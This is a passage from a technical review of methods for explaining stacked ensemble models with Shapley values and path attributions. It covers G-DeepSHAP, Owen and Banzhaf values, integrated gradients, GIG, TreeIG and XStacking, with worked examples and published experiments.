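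They recommend G-DeepSHAP for debugging or for finding scientific leads to study further, especially when the models or the number of features are very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using an interpretable model, or choosing a method that satisfies the axioms and running it to completion. They make an exception for models owned by different firms, where they consider neither alternative feasible. But their main example of such models is credit scoring, which is itself high-stakes.

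### Five networks under three meta-learners

In their experiment most directly relevant to stacking, Chen and colleagues predicted mortality using 1999 to 2014 data from NHANES, a US health survey. They trained five neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, then ran them on separate validation data to produce the meta-learners' training table. They compared a plain average, a logistic regression and boosted trees as meta-learners, and tested all the models on further held-out data.

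The plain average predicted better than any single network, the logistic regression did better than the average, and the boosted trees did best. Attributions showed that the meta-learners used the same five networks differently. The average gave them equal weight. The logistic regression relied mainly on networks 2 and 4, the two most accurate, and gave less weight to networks 0 and 3. In the boosted trees, high predictions from network 4 lowered the final mortality score.

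Network 4 was one of the two best networks, so the reversal does not mean that it was wrong about who was at risk. The trees may have used it to cancel an error that the networks shared, as can happen with a negative weight. The finding does not depend on the propagation step, because TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the networks' outputs as inputs to the boosted trees.

Chen and colleagues propagated the credits to the survey's original features and judged that most of the models gave similarly reasonable attributions, so an analyst looking only at those features would have missed the reversal. But plausible attributions are weak evidence of accuracy, because a method can credit sensible features in the wrong proportions.

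### Explaining the stack's errors

The same recursion can explain a model's error on a case instead of its prediction if the loss function, which scores the error, is added as the final level. Chen and colleagues trained a boosted-tree mortality model on NHANES data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. For the last two survey cycles, they deliberately entered body weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

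Attributions for the predictions had much the same overall shape in the training and test data, so an analyst could easily have missed the fault. The fault was visible in attributions for the error among people who had died, because their inflated weights increased the model's loss. It was not clear among survivors, because the model associated higher weight with lower mortality and the inflated weights made its correct predictions for them more confident.

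G-DeepSHAP was about 100 times faster here than KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. The researchers also ran an ablation test, which replaces the values of the features that have the largest attributions and measures how the output changes. They first replaced the features that reduced the error most, according to each method. G-DeepSHAP's choices raised the error more than any other method's. Its choices were also competitive when the researchers replaced the features that increased the error most.

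### An image network feeding boosted trees

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues connected two different types of model in series to recognise handwritten zeros. They trained a neural network to classify all ten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. They then removed its output layer and fed its 100 internal features into a boosted-tree model that decided whether the digit was a zero. The combined model had a test accuracy of 0.998. The network's internal features have no obvious meaning, so a reader would learn very little from an explanation of the trees alone.

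The researchers compared G-DeepSHAP with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, using 100 random images as baselines. For the ablation test, they took the 10% of pixels with either the largest positive or the largest negative attributions and replaced them with average values. They repeated the test 20 times, each time drawing five images that included at least one zero.

G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. It was about ten times faster than the alternatives, of which KernelSHAP was the fastest. Its images also resembled IME's, and it credited the empty centre of the zero as well as the strokes. LIME consistently credited areas around the digit.

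G-DeepSHAP's speed advantage depends on how many samples the competing methods take. Chen and colleagues gave each one 100,000, and fewer would have narrowed the gap in time but increased the sampling error. The comparison also predates estimators such as OddSHAP and ShapleyOG. IME's sampling error shrinks as it runs, so its agreement with G-DeepSHAP suggests that G-DeepSHAP's bias was too small to matter in this test, though the experiment cannot establish that for stacks in general.

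### A credit decision that combines three models

The earlier example of a bank that relies on a fraud score and a credit score comes from an experiment with applications for home-equity lines of credit (loans secured on a home). The task was to predict whether the applicant would repay within two years. Chen and colleagues removed an existing risk score from the data because it was opaque, then divided the remaining 22 features among three simulated institutions.

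| Model | Type | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Boosted trees | 3 features about when the applicant opened credit accounts |
| Credit score | Neural network | 9 features, mostly about repayment history |
| Bank's decision | Boosted trees | 10 remaining features and the two scores |

The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681 on test data. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good risk above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For every method, the researchers explained the predictions for 1,000 random applicants against 100 random baselines. They then ran an ablation test on the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions.

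G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, the best methods on this test, and several orders of magnitude faster than either. It was about ten times faster than LIME and performed much better. At that speed, a lender could explain every decision, though the test shows only that G-DeepSHAP found influential features. Ablation results depend on the order of the attributions, so a method that ranks features correctly can score well even if the sizes of its attributions are wrong.

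Shapley values were also easier to propagate through this design than through an ordinary stack, because each feature entered only one of the three models. Every combination of old and new scores used in the bank's explanation could therefore arise from some mixture of the applicant's and the baseline person's features. The $|z_1 - z_2|$ example shows what can happen when base learners share features.

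Contrary to good stacking practice, Chen and colleagues trained the simulated bank's model on the fraud and credit models' scores for the same people used to train those two models. Because these scores were in-sample predictions, the bank's model may have relied on them too heavily. Both score models also predicted repayment risk, although one stood in for a fraud detector. The comparison between explanation methods is still fair, since they all explained the same pipeline, but the large importance of the two scores may not carry over to a real bank.

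### Sharing attributions without sharing models

European lenders and credit bureaus have a legal reason to solve this problem. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision when clients such as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that the person concerned must be able to understand which personal data the decision used and how. It also held that a firm claiming trade secrets must give the protected information to an authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

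With G-DeepSHAP, the firms can build an explanation together while each keeps its own model private. Suppose an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 20 percentage points below a baseline person's.

1. The bank explains its own model. It attributes −5 points to its own features, −3 to the fraud score and −12 to the credit score.
2. The bank sends −3 to the fraud-score firm and −12 to the credit-score firm.
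3. The credit-score firm finds that the applicant's score is 60 points below the baseline person's, so each score point is worth 0.2 percentage points. Its own attributions are −45 score points for a recent missed payment and −15 for other features, which it converts to −9 and −3 percentage points. The fraud-score firm does the same with its credit.
4. Both firms return their results, and the bank gives the applicant an explanation in terms of the original features.

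In practice, the firms repeat the calculation for every baseline person and average the results. A firm whose score depends on another firm's score can pass credit back to that firm in the same way.

Chen and colleagues require every institution to cooperate and use a consistent set of baselines. The bank must therefore send a separate credit for each baseline person, and the score firms must match each credit to that person's record, because each division uses the change in score for that comparison. If the baselines are real people, every firm needs data on them. The firms must also explain the same version of the score that the bank used, on the same scale, with attribution methods that satisfy efficiency.

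Efficiency lets the bank partly check the attributions it receives. If the bank sends a score firm a credit of −12, the attributions must add up to −12. The firm could still move credit from an embarrassing feature to a harmless one without changing the total, and only someone with access to its model could detect this.

The exchange can also reveal information about the models. Suppose the credit score were a weighted sum, and the bank knew that the applicant's last missed payment was 30 months more recent than the baseline person's. The bank could then divide the 45 score points by 30 and learn that each month is worth 1.5 points. Score firms can make this harder by returning only averages over many baselines. Each score firm can also learn from the credits how much the bank relies on its product.

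Chen and colleagues argue that model-agnostic methods such as KernelSHAP are impractical here because they need access to every model, but strictly they need only the models' outputs. In the simulated pipeline, for each baseline person, the fraud firm could score all 8 mixtures of the applicant's and the baseline's values for its 3 features, and the credit firm all 512 mixtures for its 9. With 100 baselines, that is up to 52,000 scores per applicant. The bank could then estimate the whole pipeline's Shapley values by sampling, without G-DeepSHAP's bias and without seeing either model. But so many scores for invented people would also help the bank copy the scoring models, so their owners would have a strong reason to refuse.

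## Attribution rules designed for composed functions

Passing Shapley values back through the stack $F = (x_1x_2)\,x_3$ gave the three features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although their exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. Some other attribution rules give the same answer whether an analyst explains a nested function all at once or layer by layer. Game theory has rules with this property for modules that share no features. Base learners usually share features, and the rules that have the property in that case follow a path from the baseline to the instance.

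### Treating features as groups

Game theorists met this problem in politics, where one game can be nested in another. Elections in each constituency decide who sits in a parliament, and the parliament then votes. Lloyd Shapley asked whether a theorist may treat a firm or a committee as a single player. According to *The Algebraic Structures of Social Organizations* (Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio, 2025), he noted in 1964 that the Shapley value does not respect composition, and Guillermo Owen introduced a variant in 1977 that does.

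The Shapley value fails here because it lets features in the same group contribute separately. The error grows with the size of the module. For example, if a module multiplies ten features together and the model multiplies the result by an eleventh, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/11. Working layer by layer gives 1/20 to each feature inside the module and 1/2 to the one outside.

Owen's value averages a feature's marginal contribution only over orders that keep each group together. With the groups $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the same as propagation, which also treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a block. Although propagation gives the wrong Shapley values, it correctly divides the credit between the groups and then within each group.

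Owen replaced Shapley's symmetry axiom with two axioms, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls symmetry within unions and symmetry between unions. The second gives the pair $x_1x_2$ the same total credit as $x_3$. This makes sense if the groups are meaningful, such as the data held by different firms in a credit decision, but less so if a modeller chose them for convenience, because regrouping the features changes their credit, as it does under propagation.

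For separate groups, propagation matches Owen's value if the meta-learner's output is linear in each module's output when the others stay fixed, as it is for a product, and each module's output differs from its baseline value. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, when both features of $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ are in one group, Owen's value equals the Shapley value, so at the instance $(1,1)$ it gives 1/2 and −1/2, whereas propagation gave two zeros.

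### The Banzhaf value and its chain rule

The Banzhaf value averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, giving every subset the same weight. In $F$, switching $x_1$ changes the output only if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both present, which is true of one subset in four. By symmetry, each feature gets 1/4.

*A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) studies importance measures that obey a chain rule, under which a feature's value in the whole function is its value in the module times the module's value in the whole function. The Banzhaf value obeys this rule for $F$. The value of $x_1$ in the module $x_1x_2$ is 1/2 and the module's value in $F$ is 1/2, so the value of $x_1$ in $F$ is 1/4.

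To see why, suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each feature is present. Switching $x_1$ changes the module if $x_2$ is present, and a change in the module changes $F$ if $x_3$ is present. The tosses for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent, so the two probabilities multiply. For the Shapley value, suppose instead that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If $x_1$ arrives at time $t$, each of the other two is already there with probability $t$, and both are there with probability $t^2$. Because both probabilities depend on the same $t$, the average of their product is 1/3, whereas the product of their averages is 1/4.

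The Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4 in this example, although the output rises by 1. For a product of ten features, they add up to about 2% of the change. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (2024) therefore treats Shapley and Owen values as ways to divide a total, and Banzhaf values as a way to rank features. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to 1 would give each feature 1/3 in this example, but the chain rule would then fail.

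The chain rule also applies only to features inside the module. If an analyst replaces $x_1x_2$ with a single player, the attribution of $x_3$ rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because that player is present in half of all subsets, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both present in only a quarter. With several modules, the analyst must therefore collapse one at a time and keep all the features of the others. This loses much of the saving that layer-by-layer explanation is meant to provide.

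### Why ordinary stacks do not qualify

These results require modules that share no features. In Harder and colleagues' definition, the outer function may depend on a module's features only through the module's output. An ordinary stack breaks this condition because its base learners all take the same features.

Suppose the base learners are $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$, the meta-learner multiplies their outputs, and both features go from 0 to 1. The stack outputs 1 only when both features are 1, so each feature has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. Applying either rule layer by layer first assigns 1/2 to each base learner. The 1/2 for $x_1x_2$ is then split equally between the two features, and the 1/2 for the other base learner goes entirely to $x_1$, so the totals are 3/4 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$.

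As in the earlier $|z_1 - z_2|$ example, the error comes from a pair of outputs that no input can produce, here 1 for $x_1x_2$ and 0 for $x_1$. Owen's value does not apply, because it requires groups that don't overlap and $x_1$ would belong to both. Merging the overlapping groups puts all the features in a single group, and Owen's value is then the Shapley value of the whole stack.

### Following a path through the layers

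Path methods change the features gradually from baseline to instance and credit each one with the change it causes along the way. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define them for any path. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, takes the straight line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(F) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

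In the three-feature product, the line passes through the points $(t,t,t)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2x_3 = t^2$, which integrates to 1/3 between $t=0$ and $t=1$, so $x_1$ gets 1/3, as do the other two features. Software approximates the integral, usually by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

The chain rule of calculus splits the slope of a stack into layers, so that

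$$\mathrm{IG}_j(F) = \sum_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}\,(x_j - b_j)\,dt,$$

with every slope taken at the point the path has reached at $t$. Adding the terms for base learner $k$ over all features gives that base learner's credit. No step divides by a change in output, and the base learners may share features.

As the features move along the line, the module outputs $t^2$ and the third feature is $t$, so the meta-learner's inputs trace the curve $(t^2, t)$. Along this curve, the module's credit is $\int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = 2/3$ and the credit for $x_3$ is $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$. Splitting the module's 2/3 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 1/3 each, as in the end-to-end calculation.

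| Path of the meta-learner's inputs | Module | $x_3$ | Resulting $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve $(t^2, t)$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Straight line $(t, t)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

Applying IG to the meta-learner alone would use the straight line and give the propagated values again. Neural network researchers do the same calculation along the curve for hidden units and call it conductance.

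The method also handles the stack with base learners $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$. Here $x_1$ gets 1/3 through each base learner and $x_2$ gets 1/3 through the first, for totals of 2/3 and 1/3. Applying IG to the whole function, $x_1^2x_2$, gives the same totals. They differ from the Shapley values, which are 1/2 each, because IG depends on the stack's output at intermediate points such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, which no real case can have if the features are yes-or-no answers.

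An attribution can be unreasonable even when it agrees between layers. Take a single base learner $x_1 - x_2$ and a smooth meta-learner that rises steeply from 0 to 1 as its input passes 0.005. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1, 0.99)$, IG attributes 100 to $x_1$ and −99 to $x_2$, just as propagation did for the step version, while the Shapley values are 1 and 0. The IG values are so large because both features change a lot, and the meta-learner's steep slope magnifies each change even though the two almost cancel in the base learner's output.

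### Adding jumps to slopes

One assumption of integrated gradients (IG) listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is that the model is differentiable along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, where it jumps, so ordinary IG misses every change in the output. Merrill, Ward and colleagues extended IG to handle jumps in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019). They worked at ZestFinance, a credit-modelling firm that needed to explain lending models combining trees and neural networks. Their method, GIG, has four steps.

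1. Find every point where the straight line from baseline to instance crosses a tree threshold.
2. Between these points, integrate the slopes of the final output as in IG.
3. At each crossing, measure the jump in the final output and credit it to the feature whose threshold the line crosses.
4. Add up each feature's credits.

For example, suppose one base learner is a tree that outputs 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The other base learner outputs $x_2$, and the meta-learner squares the sum of the two outputs. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the stack's output rises from 0 to 4. Before the tree's threshold, $x_2$ raises the output to 0.25. The tree's jump then raises it to 2.25, and $x_2$ raises it from there to 4. The attribution is therefore 2 for $x_1$ and $0.25 + 1.75 = 2$ for $x_2$, which match their Shapley values.

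Moving the tree's threshold to 0.1 changes the GIG credits to 1.2 for $x_1$ and 2.8 for $x_2$, and moving it to 0.9 swaps them. The Shapley values both stay at 2, because they depend only on the output at the four combinations of baseline and instance values.

GIG covers many stacks but not all, because Merrill and colleagues' proof requires each jump to occur at a fixed value of an original feature. Stacks made only of trees meet this condition, as do stacks with tree base learners under a neural network or a logistic regression. A tree meta-learner above neural networks generally does not, because a threshold on a network's output is usually a curved surface in the space of the original features. The theorem therefore does not cover the most accurate stack in Chen and colleagues' mortality experiment, which put boosted trees above five networks.

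### Explaining the score the lender uses

Lenders often convert a model's raw score into a rank to approve a fixed share of applicants. The conversion is nonlinear and usually steepest where many applicants have similar scores. Two features with equal effects on the raw score can therefore have very different effects on the rank, as can also happen when log-odds are converted to probabilities.

GIG treats the conversion to a rank as one more layer and measures slopes and jumps in the rank itself. For this conversion, Merrill and colleagues use a curve made of straight segments, which has a slope almost everywhere. They point out that the simpler method of adding weighted attributions from SHAP and IG does not work with such a curve.

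They overstate the case for GIG by calling it the only method that can correctly assign credit in such systems. Sampling can estimate Shapley values for any of these functions, and their own comparison of methods lists Shapley as applicable. They object that Shapley values need an arbitrary rule for absent features and that the available software assumes independent features. But the interventional value function with one baseline is well defined even when features are strongly correlated. It does require choosing a baseline, as GIG does.

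### What the axioms establish

Merrill and colleagues begin with efficiency, linearity, the null-feature property and symmetry, then add four axioms:

- **Strong symmetry:** swapping two inputs of a function swaps their attributions, if the function is continuous along the path.
- **Insensitivity to remote change:** only the function's behaviour near the path affects the attribution.
- **Insensitivity to constant variables:** a feature with the same value in baseline and instance gets zero.
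- **Reflexivity:** exchanging baseline and instance reverses every sign.

Their theorem states that GIG is the only rule that satisfies all eight, but no rule can satisfy them as written. The symmetry axiom requires equal credit whenever swapping two features leaves the function unchanged, even if the features have different values. For $x_1 + x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and instance $(1,2)$, it requires credits of 1.5 each, while linearity, efficiency and the null-feature property require 1 and 2. The usual symmetry axiom avoids this contradiction because it applies only when the two features have equal values in the instance and equal values in the baseline.

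The repaired axioms still do not justify choosing the straight-line path. The proof relies on the 2017 claim that no other path preserves symmetry, and *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a counterexample. Lundstrom and colleagues also disproved the 2017 paper's claim that only path methods of the usual kind satisfy its axioms. That claim came from a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, but a model's output can fall as a feature increases.

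Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give axioms that single out integrated gradients (IG). For example, among paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line, which IG uses, both preserves symmetry and gives the same attributions after a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Their results cover smooth functions and common neural networks, but not trees.

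Replacing income in dollars with its logarithm can completely change a path attribution, because the transformation is not linear. Suppose a tree outputs 1 for people who earn over $40,000 and are over 45, and 0 for everyone else. The baseline person earns $10,000 and is 30, and the applicant earns $100,000 and is 60. On a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, with income in dollars, income crosses its threshold a third of the way along and age crosses halfway. The output jumps at the age threshold, so age gets all the credit. If the modeller enters income as a logarithm instead, the tree makes the same prediction for every person, but income crosses its threshold 60% of the way along, after age, and gets all the credit.

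Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) acknowledge this dependence in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* and note that interventional Shapley values do not have it. All three had worked on GIG, but in this paper they call the uniqueness claims of such methods irrelevant to most applications and argue that the choice of path matters more.

### Crossing several thresholds at once

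When several features reach their thresholds at the same point, GIG splits the jump by the Shapley formula, using the outputs just around that point. For a tree that outputs 1 only when both features exceed their thresholds, the credits between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are as follows.

| Threshold for $x_1$ | Threshold for $x_2$ | GIG credit for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
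| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The last feature to cross gets credit for the whole jump, however small the gap between the crossings. Averaging over many baselines reduces this effect because a different baseline can change which feature crosses last.

Merrill and colleagues report that in their studies, typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved several thresholds at once. Yes-or-no features could make such crossings much more common. If the software places every split on these features at 0.5, all those that differ between baseline and instance cross their thresholds together, halfway along the path. Twenty such features would create about a million combinations to evaluate, although sampling can reduce the work.

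Ward and colleagues say that GIG gives exact Shapley values for a tree whose features can only be present or absent. This is true if all the thresholds coincide. Placing one at 0.4 and another at 0.6 would not change any real prediction, but the two features in the table's tree would then get attributions of 0 and 1. The tree algorithm in their paper also omits simultaneous crossings, the case the claim depends on.

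### What the experiments show

Merrill and colleagues first trained boosted trees on a simulated two-feature classification task, with a third feature that was pure noise, a mixture of noise and the answer, or the answer itself. GIG gave the third feature almost no credit when it was noise, some when it was a mixture, and all of it when it was the answer. This is a useful check that the method works, but an easy one that many attribution methods should pass.

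In another task, the model predicted which of two overlapping ovals a point came from. GIG's attributions formed clearer groups for the two ovals and their overlap than TreeSHAP's did. The groups matched the structure of the data, but this does not show that the attributions reflect the model's calculations.

Their stacking experiment used forest cover data. They trained a neural network and a forest of randomised trees, then fitted linear and neural meta-learners to the outputs on separate data. In the versions that used ranks, GIG gave the most credit to distance to roads under both meta-learners. Distance to places where fires had started received 43% as much credit under the linear meta-learner and 64% as much under the neural one. The experiment shows that GIG can run on a mixed stack, but it had no known correct attributions or competing method for comparison.

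Ward and colleagues compared GIG with interventional Shapley values on two strongly correlated features. They trained a forest on 600 points clustered along a diagonal, then retrained it with 25, 100 or 200 extra points scattered over the whole area. They always used the original 600 points as baselines. Without the extra points, both methods gave the two features about equal credit. With 200 extra points, the Shapley values made the first feature up to six times as important as the second, while GIG's attributions changed much less.

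They explain that Shapley values depend on the model's output far from the diagonal, where it had little training data. A stack has the same problem with unfamiliar combinations of features, and following a straight line between two inputs can reduce it. In the earlier loan example, switching only income and loan amount left the listed loan share at 50% when the true share was 10%. Halfway along the straight line between the same two people, the listed share is 30% and the true share is 21%.

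However, GIG's steadiness is not evidence that it is more accurate. The extra points changed the model's output, mostly away from GIG's path, and the Shapley values reflected that change. Ward and colleagues say that neither algorithm is simply better. They prefer the straight line when nothing about the problem suggests a more meaningful path. They also prove that the two methods agree exactly on sums of single-feature functions and products of two features.

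In *TreeIG*, Hentschel (2026) developed the treatment of jumps into a fast method for tree models, crediting Merrill and colleagues with the idea for isolated jumps. On a boosted-tree model of 2,930 house prices, TreeIG took about 8 milliseconds, against 33 for TreeSHAP, and its attributions had the correct totals. With ordinary numerical integration at 1,000 points per house, the median error in the totals was 86% of the change in the prediction. TreeIG and TreeSHAP ranked the features almost identically overall, but that comparison does not show how much they differed for individual houses.

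Unlike Merrill and colleagues, who claim uniqueness, Hentschel says there is no canonical way to divide a jump when several features cross at once. Hentschel thinks the more principled convention is to average over the possible orders of crossing, which is close to GIG's rule. TreeIG explains raw scores rather than probabilities.

One version of TreeIG needs only a model's outputs, so it could explain a whole stack made of trees. It looks for jumps in the output between points along the line, then changes one feature at a time to find which caused each jump. With 17 features, 1,000 points and 300 jumps, it would need 6,100 stack evaluations per baseline, or 1.2 million for 200 baselines. The ten-pass permutation estimator needed 68,000 for the same number of features and baselines. This version of TreeIG would not work if the stack included a neural network, because the output would also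 change between jumps.

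## Training the meta-learner on explanations

The methods so far explain an existing stack. XStacking changes the stack so that the meta-learner takes the base learners' Shapley values as inputs instead of their predictions. Garouani and colleagues report that this improves accuracy and makes the stack "inherently explainable". The evidence for better accuracy is fairly good. But a model that takes explanations as inputs can still have an output that nobody can explain, and the stack is inherently explainable only under conditions that their experiments generally did not meet.

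### From K predictions to K × d Shapley values

Training has three steps.

1. Fit each of the $K$ base learners on the training data.
2. Compute the Shapley values of all $d$ features for every base learner and every training row. Join them into one row of $K \times d$ numbers.
3. Fit the meta-learner to predict the outcome from these numbers.

With three base learners and 17 features, the meta-learner's table has 51 columns instead of three. One column might contain the contribution of missed payments to the neural network's estimate. For a new applicant, the stack computes all 51 Shapley values and passes them to the meta-learner.

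The text of the short paper on XStacking describes a meta-learner that uses both the predictions and their explanations, but the paper's algorithm passes only the explanations to it.

XStacking cannot make a prediction without Shapley values, which are optional in most stacks. They take little computation for trees and linear models. For a neural network, the sampling settings from the credit example would require up to 68,000 network evaluations per applicant, compared with one in an ordinary stack. Garouani and colleagues call the added computation moderate and acceptable for most data sets. Sampling also makes the prediction random, so the same applicant could get different risk estimates unless the software fixes the random draws. The background rows become part of the model too, since replacing them changes the predictions.

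FastSHAP is one way to reduce the computation. It trains a separate network to output approximate Shapley values directly. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) point out that FastSHAP's accuracy depends on that network and its available training data.

### What the meta-learner loses and gains

Dropping the predictions loses little information, because the efficiency property of Shapley values makes each base learner's values add up to its prediction minus its average output over the background rows, which is a constant. A linear meta-learner that gives all $d$ columns of base learner $k$ the same weight $w_k$ therefore computes $\sum_k w_k f_k(x)$ plus a constant, so XStacking can reproduce any ordinary linear stack. Recovering the predictions is harder for a tree-based meta-learner, because trees split on one column at a time and need many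 splits to approximate a sum of 17 columns. Adding the $K$ predictions as extra columns would solve this with very little extra computation.

The meta-learner gains information about how each base learner reached its estimate. Suppose a base learner estimates the default risk of two applicants at 30%, against an average of 10%. Missed payments account for the first applicant's higher risk, and low income accounts for the second's. An ordinary meta-learner cannot distinguish the two applicants, but XStacking's can, and it may learn that this base learner exaggerates the effect of income. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) plotted simulated data and found no meaningful clusters in the raw data, but clusters appeared in the classifiers' Shapley values, and the pattern differed between classifiers.

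However, a meta-learner that takes the original features alongside the predictions could also tell the two applicants apart. Shapley values are calculated from the features and the fitted model, so they contain no new information about the applicant.

In classification, it also matters which output is explained. Garouani and colleagues refer to Shapley values for the "output predicted labels". If this means the predicted class, the values sum to a class label and omit the base learner's confidence, which Ting and Witten found useful to a meta-learner. If it means the probability of whichever class the base learner chose, a column's meaning changes from case to case. A positive value for missed payments could then count towards default for one applicant and towards repayment for another. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found that attributions computed for a selected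 class can leak information about that selection and make the class appear more likely than it is. Explaining the probability of default for every applicant keeps each column's meaning the same.

The columns may also mix log-odds with probabilities, as the explanation software's outputs did in *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026). Mixed units do not affect a tree's splits but can affect a support vector machine, which is sensitive to the scale of its inputs.

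### Accuracy on 29 data sets

Garouani and colleagues compared XStacking with traditional stacking on 17 classification and 12 regression data sets. The base learners were decision trees, linear or logistic regressions, and neural networks. The meta-learner was either XGBoost or a support vector machine, which for classification fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

| Task | Meta-learner | Result for XStacking |
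|---|---|---|
| Classification | Support vector machine | Equal or better accuracy on 16 of 17 |
| Classification | XGBoost | Equal or better accuracy on 14 of 17 |
| Regression | Support vector machine | Better on 11 of 12 |

The gains included 2.6% on *adult*, a census data set, and 5.9% on *vehicle*. On the regression set *cpu_small*, the mean squared error with a support vector machine as the meta-learner fell from 22.4 to 11.3. XStacking with XGBoost reduced it to 7.6, but that figure also reflects the change of meta-learner. The improvements were statistically significant across all tasks ($p < 0.01$).

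These results are good evidence that the new inputs help, at least compared with predictions alone, but not that they help because they are explanations. A stack that passed the original features to the meta-learner would be a more informative comparison, since it would also provide many more columns and a way to tell similar predictions apart.

### Shapley values from training rows

Shapley values for training rows can reflect memorisation, as in-sample predictions do. XStacking mentions cross-validation, but its algorithm fits each base learner on the training data and then computes Shapley values for the same rows.

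Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, measured how much this matters in a simulation where only one of five features affected the outcome. He trained one forest on the rows to be explained and another on separate rows, then compared their Shapley values for the same rows. One set of values explained 91% of the variance in the other for the useful feature, but 5% or less for each of the four useless features. The useless features' in-sample values mostly reflected patterns the forest had memorised. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, passenger ID had the second-largest attribution for one person, well ahead of passenger class.

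A meta-learner trained on such values could learn to rely on the column for the ID number, which would not help it make predictions for new passengers. If the test rows were kept out of both levels of training, this reliance would lower XStacking's test scores, so it would not explain the reported gains. Repeating Loecher's comparison for each base learner would show which columns are unreliable.

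An earlier method avoids the problem by using out-of-fold predictions and their Shapley values as extra features. In *Shapley-based feature augmentation*, Antwarg, Galed and colleagues (2023) found that this method outperformed several other ways of adding features.

Out-of-fold Shapley values can still be less consistent than out-of-fold predictions. When features are correlated, such as age and years in employment, models from different folds may rely on different ones. The column of Shapley values for age then means different things in different rows, and a base learner refitted on all the data may not match any of the fold models. Keeping the fold models and averaging their Shapley values for new cases would reduce this mismatch.

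### Evidence from similar designs

XStacking itself seems to lack independent tests, but researchers have tested the underlying idea in other forms. In *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations*, Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues (2022) trained boosted trees on nine data sets, most of them financial, and fed the trees' Shapley values to a neural network. On six of the nine, this network had a better AUC than one trained on the original features. That is a fairly easy test to pass, because the network given Shapley values can recover the boosted trees' output by adding up its inputs.

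They also used the second network to recheck cases that the boosted trees had already classified. For cases classified as positive, it did significantly better than a network using the original features, but not significantly better than the boosted trees alone. For cases classified as negative, it beat both. The researchers reported the best scores over nine possible values for each decision threshold. This probably favoured the two-step systems a little, because their two thresholds gave them 81 combinations to choose from, while the boosted trees had nine.

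Ko, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Based Feature Augmentation and Stacking Ensemble Learning*, came closer to comparing inputs directly. They built separate models for eight patients to detect abnormal blood potassium from heartbeats. Seven neural networks each used a different part of the heartbeat or a combination of parts. Another model combined their predictions, and Ko and colleagues computed out-of-fold Shapley values for those predictions. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for two of the four final classifiers.

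| Final classifier | Predictions only | Best setting with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.594 | 0.785 (Shapley values only) |
| CatBoost | 0.595 | 0.659 (both) |

Results varied widely between patients, which the averages do not show. For one patient, Shapley values alone raised the F1 score from about 0.66 to 0.998 with all four classifiers. For another, CatBoost identified no abnormal heartbeats from Shapley values alone.

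The source of the Shapley values also mattered. With logistic regression as the final classifier, the first patient's improvement appeared only when the values came from CatBoost, one of four models tried. The Shapley values of a logistic regression's log-odds are shifted and rescaled copies of its inputs, so they add little to a second logistic regression. CatBoost's values also contain the nonlinear patterns it has learned. Adding CatBoost probably explains part of the improvement, though not all of it, since CatBoost did poorly on average when it made the final prediction from the seven outputs itself.

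In this design, the Shapley values describe how the seven networks' predictions contribute to the final classifier's output. Even a perfect explanation of that classifier would therefore not show which points in the heartbeat contributed.

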